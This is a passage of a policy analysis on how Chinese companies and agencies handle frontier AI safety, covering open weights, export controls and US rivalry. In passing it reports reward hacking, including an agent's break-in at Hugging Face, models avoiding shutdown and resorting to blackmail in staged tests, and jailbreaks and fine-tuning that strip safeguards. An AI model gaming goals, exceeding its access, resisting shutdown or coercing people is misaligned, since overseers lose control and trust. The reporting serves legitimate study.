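Z.ai's attempt at transparency went less well. The company had worked with Chinese security teams and used its systems to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. It created a public ledger to track them, disclosing 53 at launch and keeping the rest secret while the projects' maintainers were told. Colville reports that the company later removed the ledger from its website and said it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Chinese rules restrict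 how companies disclose vulnerabilities, so even a firm that wants to be open may have to give the state control over what it publishes.

### Moonshot, ByteDance and DeepSeek

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, tried to limit what its model learned by removing dangerous cyber-related data from the training material. In principle, this should last longer than training the model to refuse, because users cannot unlock knowledge the model never acquired. But the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*.

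The likely explanation is that attacking software requires much the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot wanted its model to be good at programming. Its experience suggests that companies cannot rely on filtering to keep a strong coding model from becoming a strong hacking tool. Filtering may work better for biology, where some dangerous knowledge is more specialised. The IDAIS scientists recommended it in London for biological data, and Moonshot's experience does not show that they were wrong.

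In October 2026, ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, told staff that it was creating a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, Yan Lin leads it and reports directly to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. ByteDance moved its Responsible AI team and some of the people who worked on chat models into the department. The department will write rules for how models should behave, build tests and safeguards, and prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Chinese media called Seed China's first frontier laboratory with a separate department of this kind, since others had mostly left safety to the parent company's compliance staff.

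Seed planned to hire ten researchers initially, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports a promise to give the team computing power and research resources comparable to those of the teams that build frontier models. That promise matters more than the hiring, because safety researchers can't test large models properly without computing power. Outsiders will find the promise hard to verify, but they can check whether Seed publishes thresholds and test results, and whether it delays any products.

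ByteDance's stated reason was partly commercial. In a recruitment post quoted by IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, Seed described safety and alignment as core abilities that will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. A business customer will not give an agent access to its accounts if the agent might take unauthorised actions. This demand from customers makes some safety work easier to fund than the advocates' warnings alone would. It gives companies much less reason to spend money on preventing a bioweapon, which would harm the public but probably not the customer.

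DeepSeek has published safety research rather than announcing a new department. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, the company rated the model's own safety as moderate, comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated safety as superior when the model ran with DeepSeek's risk control system. The company also wrote that attackers could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, that better reasoning made such plans more workable, and that users could weaken a public model's protections through further training. These disclosures were unusually frank for a developer whose strategy depended on giving the model away.

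DeepSeek's later work includes ways to reduce reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Concordia AI covered this work in October 2026. The best-known example of reward hacking is an OpenAI agent from 2016 that was supposed to finish a boat race but instead circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets for points. The problem became more serious once agents could use real computers. OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July.

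Alibaba's researchers have worked on the same problem. In a June 2026 paper, the Qwen team concluded that reward hacking was "not a bug that can be patched", because training long enough on any imperfect goal encourages it. Alibaba's DAMO Academy had earlier shown that a debate between two strong models can help a weaker one learn to supervise them. Chinese companies do some serious technical safety research, but most of it also makes agents more reliable and therefore easier to sell. Blomquist and colleagues worried about this overlap between safety and capability.

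### The argument over open weights

Chinese developers release many of the world's leading open-weight models, so the industry's strongest disagreement about safety is over whether they should continue. The first argument for openness is that a state-run laboratory or a university can download a model and look for hidden behaviour without the company's permission. CAICT could test 15 models from three companies because the weights were public, and British researchers can examine DeepSeek's models in ways that Chinese researchers cannot examine GPT-6.

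Another argument for open models is that they help defenders. A hospital or a small software project can run one on its own machines to find weaknesses before an attacker does, without sending private code to a foreign company. The 2,436 vulnerabilities Z.ai found show what this might look like on a larger scale. But only 53 of those flaws were public at the time of the announcement, and Z.ai planned to publish the weights about two weeks after launch. Unless maintainers worked unusually fast, attackers would have had a capable tool before many of the affected projects were fixed.

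Chinese officials care most about wider access. Open models let poorer countries use AI cheaply, and they also serve China's interests. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists the benefits to China as goodwill abroad, customers for Chinese cloud services, and attention that helps start-ups attract investment and staff. Open models also spare companies with few advanced chips from serving every user themselves. According to Trivium China, about 70 percent of derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones.

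Officials have made openness part of the country's image. Open source was the main theme of the November 2026 World Internet Conference, which the CAC co-hosts, and Colville recorded a claim there that it "reflects the magnanimity of traditional Chinese culture". Xi's endorsement in July was less definite than many foreign newspapers assumed. He used the slogan "open source and openness" (开源开放), which ASPI traces to the 2017 AI plan, where it seems to mean sharing in a broad sense. Alibaba did announce two days into the conference that Qwen 3.8 would be open, after keeping Qwen 3.7 closed. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and that Alibaba had kept some models more closed for business reasons.

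Some in China share the objections to open weights. DeepSeek acknowledged that users can undo a public model's protections. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has warned that people could fine-tune models to remove their safety training, then use them to obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological materials. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which surveys policies in China and elsewhere, emphasises that nobody can recall published weights. A developer that learns of a dangerous ability after release can therefore correct only the next version.

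The two sides of the debate over openness are partly arguing about different models. Openly releasing a model that writes essays and fixes ordinary software has large benefits and adds little danger. But if a model can break into a power company, a single malicious user may do more harm than thousands of careful inspectors can prevent. Chinese open models are approaching that level of capability. A joint American and British evaluation cited by Lawfare found Kimi K3 roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months earlier.

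Both arguments therefore support treating models differently according to what they can do. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Chinese officials may introduce such a system, which they call "tiered governance" (分级管理). The legal scholars who wrote in *Science* with staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek want something similar. Z.ai applied an informal version to GLM-5.3, deciding both how dangerous the model was and how long to wait. A proper system would give at least one of those decisions to someone else.

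### What the October 2026 export controls change

The government's first move towards such a system came through trade law. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. A frontier model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions, which ChinaTalk sets out:

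- **Training:** its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this, and the largest have used about a fifth as much.
- **Size:** it has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.
- **Rank:** it is among the world's top ten on a public leaderboard for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or something similar.

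The ranking condition is the vaguest because the ministries have not said which leaderboards count. A fairly small model could therefore need a licence because it is popular. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters, well under the size limit, but might still need a licence under this condition.

How the rules would affect a company depends on how it sends its technology abroad. The arrangements below come from ChinaTalk, from The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) and from Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*:

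| What the company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a model through an app, website or API | No licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Not covered |
| Publishes the weights of a new model that meets a condition | "Automatic" licence |
| Runs such a model on its own servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Sells or licenses the core technology to a foreign firm | Ordinary licence |
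| Exports a model trained on China's most sensitive data | Prohibited |

How the rules affect open-weight models depends almost entirely on what "automatic" means. A commerce ministry spokesperson suggested that a company could report a release and go ahead immediately. But automatic licences for goods usually take up to ten working days, and China has no established procedure for technology. Colville expects officials to monitor releases rather than block them, but notes that they could later use the same system to delay or stop one. Under these rules, the state could impose a wait like the two weeks Z.ai chose in August.

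The clauses on cyberattacks are closest to the advocates' concerns. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ministries would prohibit the export of powerful AI systems for generating malicious code and evading detection if they could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville's summary of this category also includes sandbox escape and self-replication, both of which the IDAIS scientists have warned about. Tools that find vulnerabilities would need a licence. A model like GLM-5.3 might therefore face more scrutiny for its hacking capabilities than for its size.

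However, these controls limit only exports, so a company could still build such a system and use it inside China. For most frontier models, the conditions are based on size, computing power and rank rather than danger. ChinaTalk considers the controls on frontier models mainly a way to protect intellectual property. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also stressed the need to stop core technologies from leaving the country. The commerce ministry did say it wanted to keep AI under human control, but the design of the controls fits the commercial motive better than the safety one.

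Only the registration requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register new exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry in advance, and also register exports already under way. Officials can use this to learn who is sending what abroad, although Akin wrote in November that it was still unsettled which activities companies must register. Developers also have a reason to publish quickly, because the final rules would not cover anything already public. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, a system that helps models run faster and might have needed a licence if released later.

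*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that the main effect of the proposed controls so far on foreign businesses that build on Chinese models is uncertainty about future releases. Public comment closed on 15 November. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the expanded controls as a proposal.

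## What keeps safety a minority concern within China?

Chinese officials restrict AI firmly when something worries them enough, but they usually worry most about political content, and their superiors usually reward growth. Many officials accept that people could lose control of advanced AI, but they treat it as a problem for later, and no ministry clearly has the job of preparing for it. Chinese companies are short of revenue and advanced chips, so they have few reasons to do safety work without being asked. China also has no independent groups that could press the companies or the state to do more.

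### Development comes first

According to Singer and Sheehan, people in Party circles often repeat the saying "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Zhang Linghan, the law professor who served on the UN's AI advisory body, used it as the title of an analysis. Singer and Sheehan think it captures how policy changed when regulators softened the generative AI rules in 2023. The reasoning seems to be that a country that falls behind in AI will be poorer and will depend on rivals for a technology it needs. Safety advocates who propose a delay therefore have to show that it would make China more secure.

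The doctrine also affects how agencies make rules. After ChatGPT appeared, the NDRC, the economic planning agency, promoted reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy, particularly business confidence. A rule requiring developers to test for months before release would probably do badly in such a review, because reviewers would see its cost immediately but couldn't observe the accidents it prevented.

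AI Plus, the programme for spreading AI through the economy, has turned the doctrine into targets. In mid-2025 Singer and Sheehan described it as a rallying cry rather than a plan. The State Council issued formal opinions on it that August. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay for the American think tank SCSP, reports the main targets, which are for adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, the last year of the current five-year plan.

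Frontier safety has nothing comparable:

| | Adoption of AI | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| National target | Over 70 percent by 2027, over 90 percent by 2030 | A general call in the AI Plus opinions to improve safety/security |
| Provincial target | For example, an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan in Liaoning by 2027 | None known |
| How superiors assess local leaders | Jobs, business and tax growth, innovation | Indirectly at most, through social stability |
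| Resources | Subsidies, office space, some computing power, state investment | Grants and laboratory budgets, with no known national total |

Graylin and colleagues found that local AI policies all trace back to the criteria used to assess officials. A mayor can therefore expect credit for attracting a robotics company, but probably not for funding tests of biological risk. State spending is harder to compare than the targets, because nobody seems to have published a figure for frontier safety.

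Still, China's leaders don't always put development first. During the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, the authorities also devastated the private tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars. Singer and Sheehan explain this as part of a cycle in which leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel weak. By 2025 only the first condition for tightening held, because DeepSeek had restored confidence in Chinese AI while the economy remained poor.

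China's leaders have accepted large economic losses for aims they cared about, but frontier safety has not yet been one of them. The doctrine therefore can't fully explain why frontier safety ranks so low.

### A danger for later

The clearest official argument for waiting comes from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank and testing body. On 24 November 2025 it published a 58-page safety report that ranks risks by severity, likelihood and "technological maturity", which presumably means how developed the relevant AI is. Concordia AI summarised the ranking:

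| Priority | Risks | CAICT's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious harms that already occur in current systems | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, and the technology is mature |
| Medium to low | AGI that becomes self-aware or escapes control | Very severe, but unlikely soon, and the technology is immature |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or harms of limited scope | Little threat for now |

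CAICT added that loss of control deserves long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But its method counts immature technology against distant risks twice. It treats low likelihood and immature technology as separate reasons for a lower priority, even though the immaturity is the main reason to think that loss of control is unlikely soon.

A ranking by expected harm could instead put loss of control above a data leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leak would do 10 units of harm and has a 90 percent chance of happening this year, while loss of control would do a million units and has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected harm is 9 units from the leak and 100 from loss of control. CAICT could fairly reply that nobody knows the real probability, and that a large enough invented disaster would justify almost any policy.

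CAICT's own later work shows how uncertain the likelihoods are. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (CAICT, 2026), a separate report published in January 2026, doesn't include the ranking. It calls the probability of someone using AI for biological or chemical weapons hard to calculate. It also describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84 percent. A closing passage places AI that surpasses human intelligence, and perhaps becomes self-aware, in the distant future, but the report also says that research on superintelligence is already moving from theory into early practice. A model that resists shutdown in a staged test is still far from escaping human control, but these results make the problem look less remote than the ranking implies.

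Some people in China also trust the state to contain whatever happens. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes the response one might expect in Beijing to a rogue AI: pull the plug, black out the internet and detain the people responsible. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* connects this confidence to the pandemic, when the government locked down whole cities and tracked millions of residents. The confidence is reasonable for a chatbot that runs on one company's servers in Hangzhou, but less so for an open-weight model that thousands of people abroad have downloaded.

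Advocates of earlier action reply that governments should prepare for the worst outcome rather than the most likely one. Zhou Hui, who leads work on a model AI law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. He wants a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, makes a similar case in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025). He asks what an AI "Chernobyl" would look like and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and backup systems that tolerate failure.

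These replies answer the objection about probability better than the one about timing. If AGI is decades away, as Huang Tiejun believes, an official can agree with Weng and still leave the work to a successor. Another obstacle is that Chinese experts had not yet agreed how to define "loss of control" when CAICT was ranking that risk. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of the term, as it applies to AI, in Chinese literature.

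CAICT also made its ranking before the most alarming events of 2026, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, which Chan says Chinese state media covered widely. Opinion in companies may be shifting too. Xiao Qian writes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) that DeepSeek head Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie have both recently spoken publicly about AGI, emphasising safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them.

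### Content takes most of the attention

When Chinese regulators examine a public chatbot, they mostly check its answers on politics. Singer and Sheehan report that specialised CAC teams have audited companies, focusing heavily on how often their models handle sensitive questions correctly. The CAC's workload has grown quickly, with 64 generative AI services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Developers have no legal duty, however, to test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, according to NDTV.

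Lee argues that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking content rules, which could jeopardise their business, than about future dangerous capabilities. A manager with few testers will probably assign them to the questions that could keep a product off the market. Nobody has published figures on how safety staff divide their time, so this is an inference from the rules and from what insiders say. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information.

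The security agencies have similar priorities. State Security Minister Chen Yixin's September 2026 essay covered six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. Lee notes Chen's warning that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. Chen's remedies included stronger Party leadership and closer monitoring, but not slower development.

Testing bodies can lose interest in catastrophic risk. In April 2024, CAICT's safety benchmark included items on whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. But ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* notes that the update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. CAICT broadened its testing again in February 2026, adding tests for deception and loss of control.

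Work on ordinary cybersecurity also takes up staff time, but it may help the advocates more than it hurts them. An official who starts with data leaks from AI agents soon has to consider what a capable agent could do to a power grid. Chan describes how an American security company used AI to build an experimental tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. The company did not release it, but the experiment worried people in China. According to NDTV, officials have since drafted a cybercrime law that would make companies monitor their models and prevent people from using them to write malicious code. If the law passes, concern about hacking will have led to a binding duty to address one kind of frontier risk. Years of warnings about superintelligence have not led to such a duty.

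Political content may also take up less of regulators' time. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Tiananmen does less damage than a viral post. They think this may partly explain why regulators relaxed slightly after 2023. But regulators will spend the time saved on frontier risks only if someone decides they should.

### No ministry in charge of catastrophe

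Chinese ministries compete for control of AI policy because it affects their budgets and their officials' careers. Singer and Sheehan identify the science ministry, MOST, as the key agency from 2017 to early 2020, the CAC from then until late 2022, and the CAC and NDRC together after that. For the period that began in 2025, they list the key agency as "TBD".

These changes hurt the advocates in particular because MOST was probably their closest partner in government. It set up the expert committee that Xue Lan chairs and sent its vice minister to Bletchley. It has since lost influence to an internet regulator concerned with content and a planning agency concerned with growth.

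Lee divides the bureaucracy in a similar way, with the Ministry of State Security and the CAC favouring control, and the NDRC and the industry ministry favouring speed. A smaller community, with links to MOST and Shanghai AI Laboratory, works on frontier risk but has far less authority. Lee admits that this division is imperfect, since the industry ministry also signed the rules on labelling AI content. Lee also finds little sign in the Chinese military's published doctrine that the military would support restraint.

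This system is poorly suited to catastrophic risk because the risk falls within so many agencies' work. If a model could help someone design a virus, the health, science, industry and security authorities would all have some reason to act, and each could reasonably expect another to go first. Zhou Hui complains that AI governance suffers from poor coordination and unclear authority. The power he proposes for the State Council would at least make clear who could order a halt.

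Even at a government-run conference, AI safety can get little attention from leaders. At the CAC's World Internet Conference in November 2025, a committee co-led by Zeng Yi published a report on risks to "even human survival". It proposed international emergency procedures that could include suspending dangerous experiments. Concordia AI found that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

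The missing mandate may be a result of safety's low priority rather than a cause of it. Content control is also complicated and involves many agencies, but the leadership cared about it and put the CAC in charge. Competition between agencies can also help the advocates if agencies start to want responsibility for frontier safety. TC260's new working group and the joint policy on AI agents suggest that this may have begun, though neither gave one body responsibility for catastrophic risk.

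### Low revenue and scarce chips

Chinese developers compete largely on price. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026, and attributes their popularity partly to low cost. It also argues that models are becoming interchangeable. Among users of the coding tool Cursor, the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. A company that delays a release for a month of tests may therefore lose customers to a rival.

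The companies also have little money to spare. Graylin and colleagues found that text chatbots and general assistants bring in little revenue in China, and that more of the laboratories' income now comes from abroad. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups also fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier.

Computing power is the other shortage. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that adapting models to them took up engineers' time. Several argued that American chip restrictions make AI less safe because laboratories without enough chips test less thoroughly. This is plausible, since thorough tests of an agent can use a lot of computing power. But the argument also suits people who want the restrictions lifted, and Z.ai spent two weeks evaluating GLM-5.3 despite them.

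Safety staff often lack influence inside their own companies. In its January report, CAICT writes that a small department can hardly move a large corporate group (小部门难以撬动大集团). A single business unit usually handles AI safety, while important decisions also involve the research, IT and legal departments. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu helped with the report, so CAICT probably knows the problem well.

Companies may also have political reasons to avoid standing out. Singer and Sheehan think developers used to have wide latitude over frontier safety, but may now hesitate to depart from norms they believe the Party wants. A founder who said publicly that AI might kill everyone would contradict the government's optimism without knowing how officials would react.

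Disclosure remains uneven. NDTV cites a Concordia finding that only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026. According to CAICT, 18 companies described their safety practices in July 2025 under the industry's voluntary commitments, which shows that many will disclose something when a state-backed body asks.

DeepSeek's approach to safety is hard to explain by commercial pressure alone. Graylin and colleagues describe the company as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model, so it should face less market pressure than its rivals. Yet AI Frontiers noted that it was missing from the second round of company safety commitments in 2025, and Lee cites a report that it tests for frontier risks internally without publishing the results. American developers also compete fiercely, but several have published safety frameworks.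 Price competition probably makes safety work harder to fund, but the lack of any requirement to do it seems to matter more.

### No organised pressure from outside

In the United States, parents sue chatbot companies, unions campaign over jobs and local groups oppose data centres. China has almost no such opposition. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes this to political control rather than consent. Since Xi came to power in 2012, the authorities have crushed independent organisations, jailed human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. People can complain online about scams or lost jobs, but they have no independent groups to organise those complaints into political pressure.

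Wang's main example is Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned that a proposed national online identity system would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account. Censors have also removed articles that called for access to foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island". Lao's case concerned state surveillance, a much more sensitive subject than loss of control over AI, so it doesn't show that a warning about rogue AI would be treated the same way.

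Opinion surveys suggest that Chinese people are optimistic about AI but also want rules. Their results measure different things:

| Survey | Question or statement | Result in China | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, in 47 countries | Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69 percent said yes | 35 percent |
| Survey published by the Jamestown Foundation | "AI should be regulated by the Chinese government" | 85.3 percent agreed, 6 percent disagreed | 82 percent supported regulation in a 2022 poll |
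| The Paper, March 2024 | Whether continued development might lead to loss of control | 63 percent agreed | None |

Wang cites the KPMG result without giving the exact wording or the size of the Chinese sample. The Paper's respondents were mostly under 35. The Jamestown Foundation result is the most relevant to policy, but a Chinese respondent risks nothing by agreeing that the government should regulate AI and might feel that disagreeing is risky. The three results are compatible, since someone can like AI, worry about where it leads and expect the state to deal with it. None of them suggests that the public would oppose stricter safety rules.

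The lack of organised opposition probably affects frontier safety less than it affects privacy or workers' rights. Most of the American campaigns Wang describes concern present harms, and China's best-known safety advocates already have access to officials. Wang also notes that the state can act quickly on social harms when it chooses, as it has with chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. AI Frontiers collected 60 or more media items showing that foreign warnings about superintelligence also circulate in China.

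Advocates still lack independent groups that can publicly embarrass a company that breaks its promises, and journalists who can freely investigate a laboratory accident that the state wants to keep quiet. The advocates' ideas also face less criticism, which can leave them vague and easier for officials to praise and then ignore. Logogram finds the views of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo sensible in outline but sometimes fuzzy, as if they had never gone through rigorous debate.

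### Ranking the barriers

The ranking below is based on how firmly the evidence shows that each barrier exists and holds frontier safety back, not on how hard each would be to remove.

| Rank | Barrier | Main weakness in the evidence | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention to political content | No figures on staff time | Slightly weaker, as officials add cyber and agent risks |
| 2 | Priority of development | No figures for safety spending; leaders have sacrificed growth before | Stronger, because AI Plus now has targets and dates |
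| 3 | Belief that loss of control is distant | CAICT's ranking is one institution's view, from 2025 | Clearly weaker |
| 4 | No organised pressure | The effect on frontier safety is uncertain | Little change |
| 5 | No clear mandate | May be a result of low priority | Slightly weaker |
| 6 | Commercial pressure | Relies partly on companies' own complaints; DeepSeek doesn't fit | Mixed: a few companies do more, but competition remains intense |

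Content control comes first because it appears in binding rules, in the tests companies must pass and in insiders' accounts. Sheehan and Singer found the same "unwavering focus" on it in the 2025 version of TC260's framework, even as concern about loss of control grew.

The change in beliefs matters most for the advocates. In August 2024 Sheehan reported that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities. Around the same time, an expert interviewed by the China Media Project said that leaders no longer saw AI governance mainly as a matter of public opinion that they could leave to the CAC. Two years later Xi talked about loss of control, and a senior CAC official warned of its "extreme" form. The belief that the danger is remote also reinforces several of the other barriers. Officials who thought the danger was close would have a reason to assign a ministry, pay for tests and accept some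 delay.

CAICT has published a long safety report each year since 2023. If the next report uses the same priority scale, it will show whether the events of 2026 have raised loss of control above medium-to-low priority.

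## How does rivalry with the United States affect the advocates?

Rivalry with the United States makes any limit on AI development harder to defend in China, because a limit can look like surrender to a competitor. It also gives Chinese officials a security reason to worry about powerful models. Both effects were visible over three days in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, called for slower AI development. The next day, China's state security minister warned about American models, and on 14 September the foreign ministry responded to Amodei by complaining of "fearmongering".

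### A slowdown that depends on staying ahead

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argued that AI's abilities were outpacing its safeguards. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), he predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wanted independent monitors inside AI companies and coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies. He accepted that slowing down worldwide would require China's cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him.

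Amodei also wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He reasoned that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party allows.

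A Chinese official could agree with everything Amodei wrote about dangerous agents and still dislike a plan that gives American companies time to be cautious by keeping Chinese companies behind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies are eight months ahead. They could delay their strongest models by up to eight months before Chinese companies caught up. If chip controls stretched the lead to twelve months, American companies could delay for four more months, and Chinese companies would be four months further behind.

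Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that the United States would ever feel its lead was large enough to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. If she is right, the United States might never slow down, even with chip controls in place.

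### How Beijing answered

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. China Daily called the appeal a "coordinated play" by the three American companies. In the passages quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the newspaper said the companies wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

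These replies attack Amodei's motives and China's exclusion, but they don't deny the danger. China Daily also wrote that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and pointed to their planned talks on AI safety. According to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, Global Times warned that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control. The next day, a Global Times article by Chen Qingrui (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quoted Chinese experts who said that even the winner of an AI race could not escape the risks.

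Chinese regulators were also publishing similar warnings. On the day Guo spoke, TC260 released version 3.0 of its safety framework, which discusses self-improving AI and models that resist shutdown. Beijing evidently did not object to a Chinese committee raising the subject.

Still, neither state media editorial, as quoted, proposed any limit on Chinese developers, and a call for cooperation does not commit China to anything. The suspicion of American motives had some basis, because Amodei had asked for chip controls in the same essay. American opponents of a slowdown also pointed to China. President Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. The Chinese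 experts in Qi's article concluded that Americans on both sides of the argument wanted to contain China.

### What the advocates said

In September, Brian Tse made the mild comment that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks. A forum that Tsinghua co-hosted in Hong Kong on 2 December offers better evidence. It took place two days after Amodei and Altman had published new essays. Altman wrote that slowing his company's internal development had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei proposed laws that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help.

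Gao Wen, who had warned in 2021 that self-improving AI could end in catastrophe, told the forum that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he opposed restricting AI because of "one concern or another". But he made an exception for systems that might exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, a Free Press Journal article relaying a South China Morning Post report, says the panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. If so, Gao's exception could cover the most advanced work at several companies, and his position is closer to Amodei's speed limit than the headlines suggest.

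Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that he nevertheless didn't favour slowing development. These views are hard to reconcile, because a developer that can't predict when a model will cross a limit can't rely on stopping just before it, and so has a reason to leave some margin.

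Gong Ke, who directs a national institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace. He took civil aviation as his model, because strict safety rules coexist with innovation there, and called for mandatory incident reporting. The comparison supports more regulation than China now has, since aviation authorities certify a new aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground it later.

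Rivalry probably influenced what these people said, but it is hard to tell how much. A Chinese scientist who endorsed Amodei's plan in September would have seemed to endorse chip controls against China. But Gao had already described AGI as distant in 2024, and most Chinese advocates weren't calling for a halt before Amodei's plan. Some may simply think a general slowdown is a bad idea.

### Chips and caution

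American export controls had already damaged official contact over AI safety. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy at the White House under President Biden, told ChinaTalk that Beijing first gave American proposals for talks a "cold shoulder", partly because it was angry about the controls. It later agreed to talk, after realising that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose.

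The controls also give opponents of restraint an argument. If Washington is trying to hold Chinese AI back, a Chinese scientist who proposes a delay seems to be helping it do so. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, sees a more general trap, in which each country seeks safety through a technological lead and makes both less secure. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises her argument and those of several other Chinese experts.

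Chinese practitioners say they lack the computing power to test models thoroughly, and Beijing's choices have contributed to this shortage along with Washington's. Gewirtz said that Chinese regulators had stopped companies from buying Nvidia chips for fear of giving the United States leverage. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it could buy under licence.

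The controls arguably make AI safer. If they keep Chinese companies some months behind, Chinese officials can see what goes wrong with American models before they face the same problems at home. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies' testing for frontier risks is nowhere near the American level, which suggests that they need this time. But the companies would have to use it to prepare, and a company trying to catch up has good reason to use its limited computing power for training instead.

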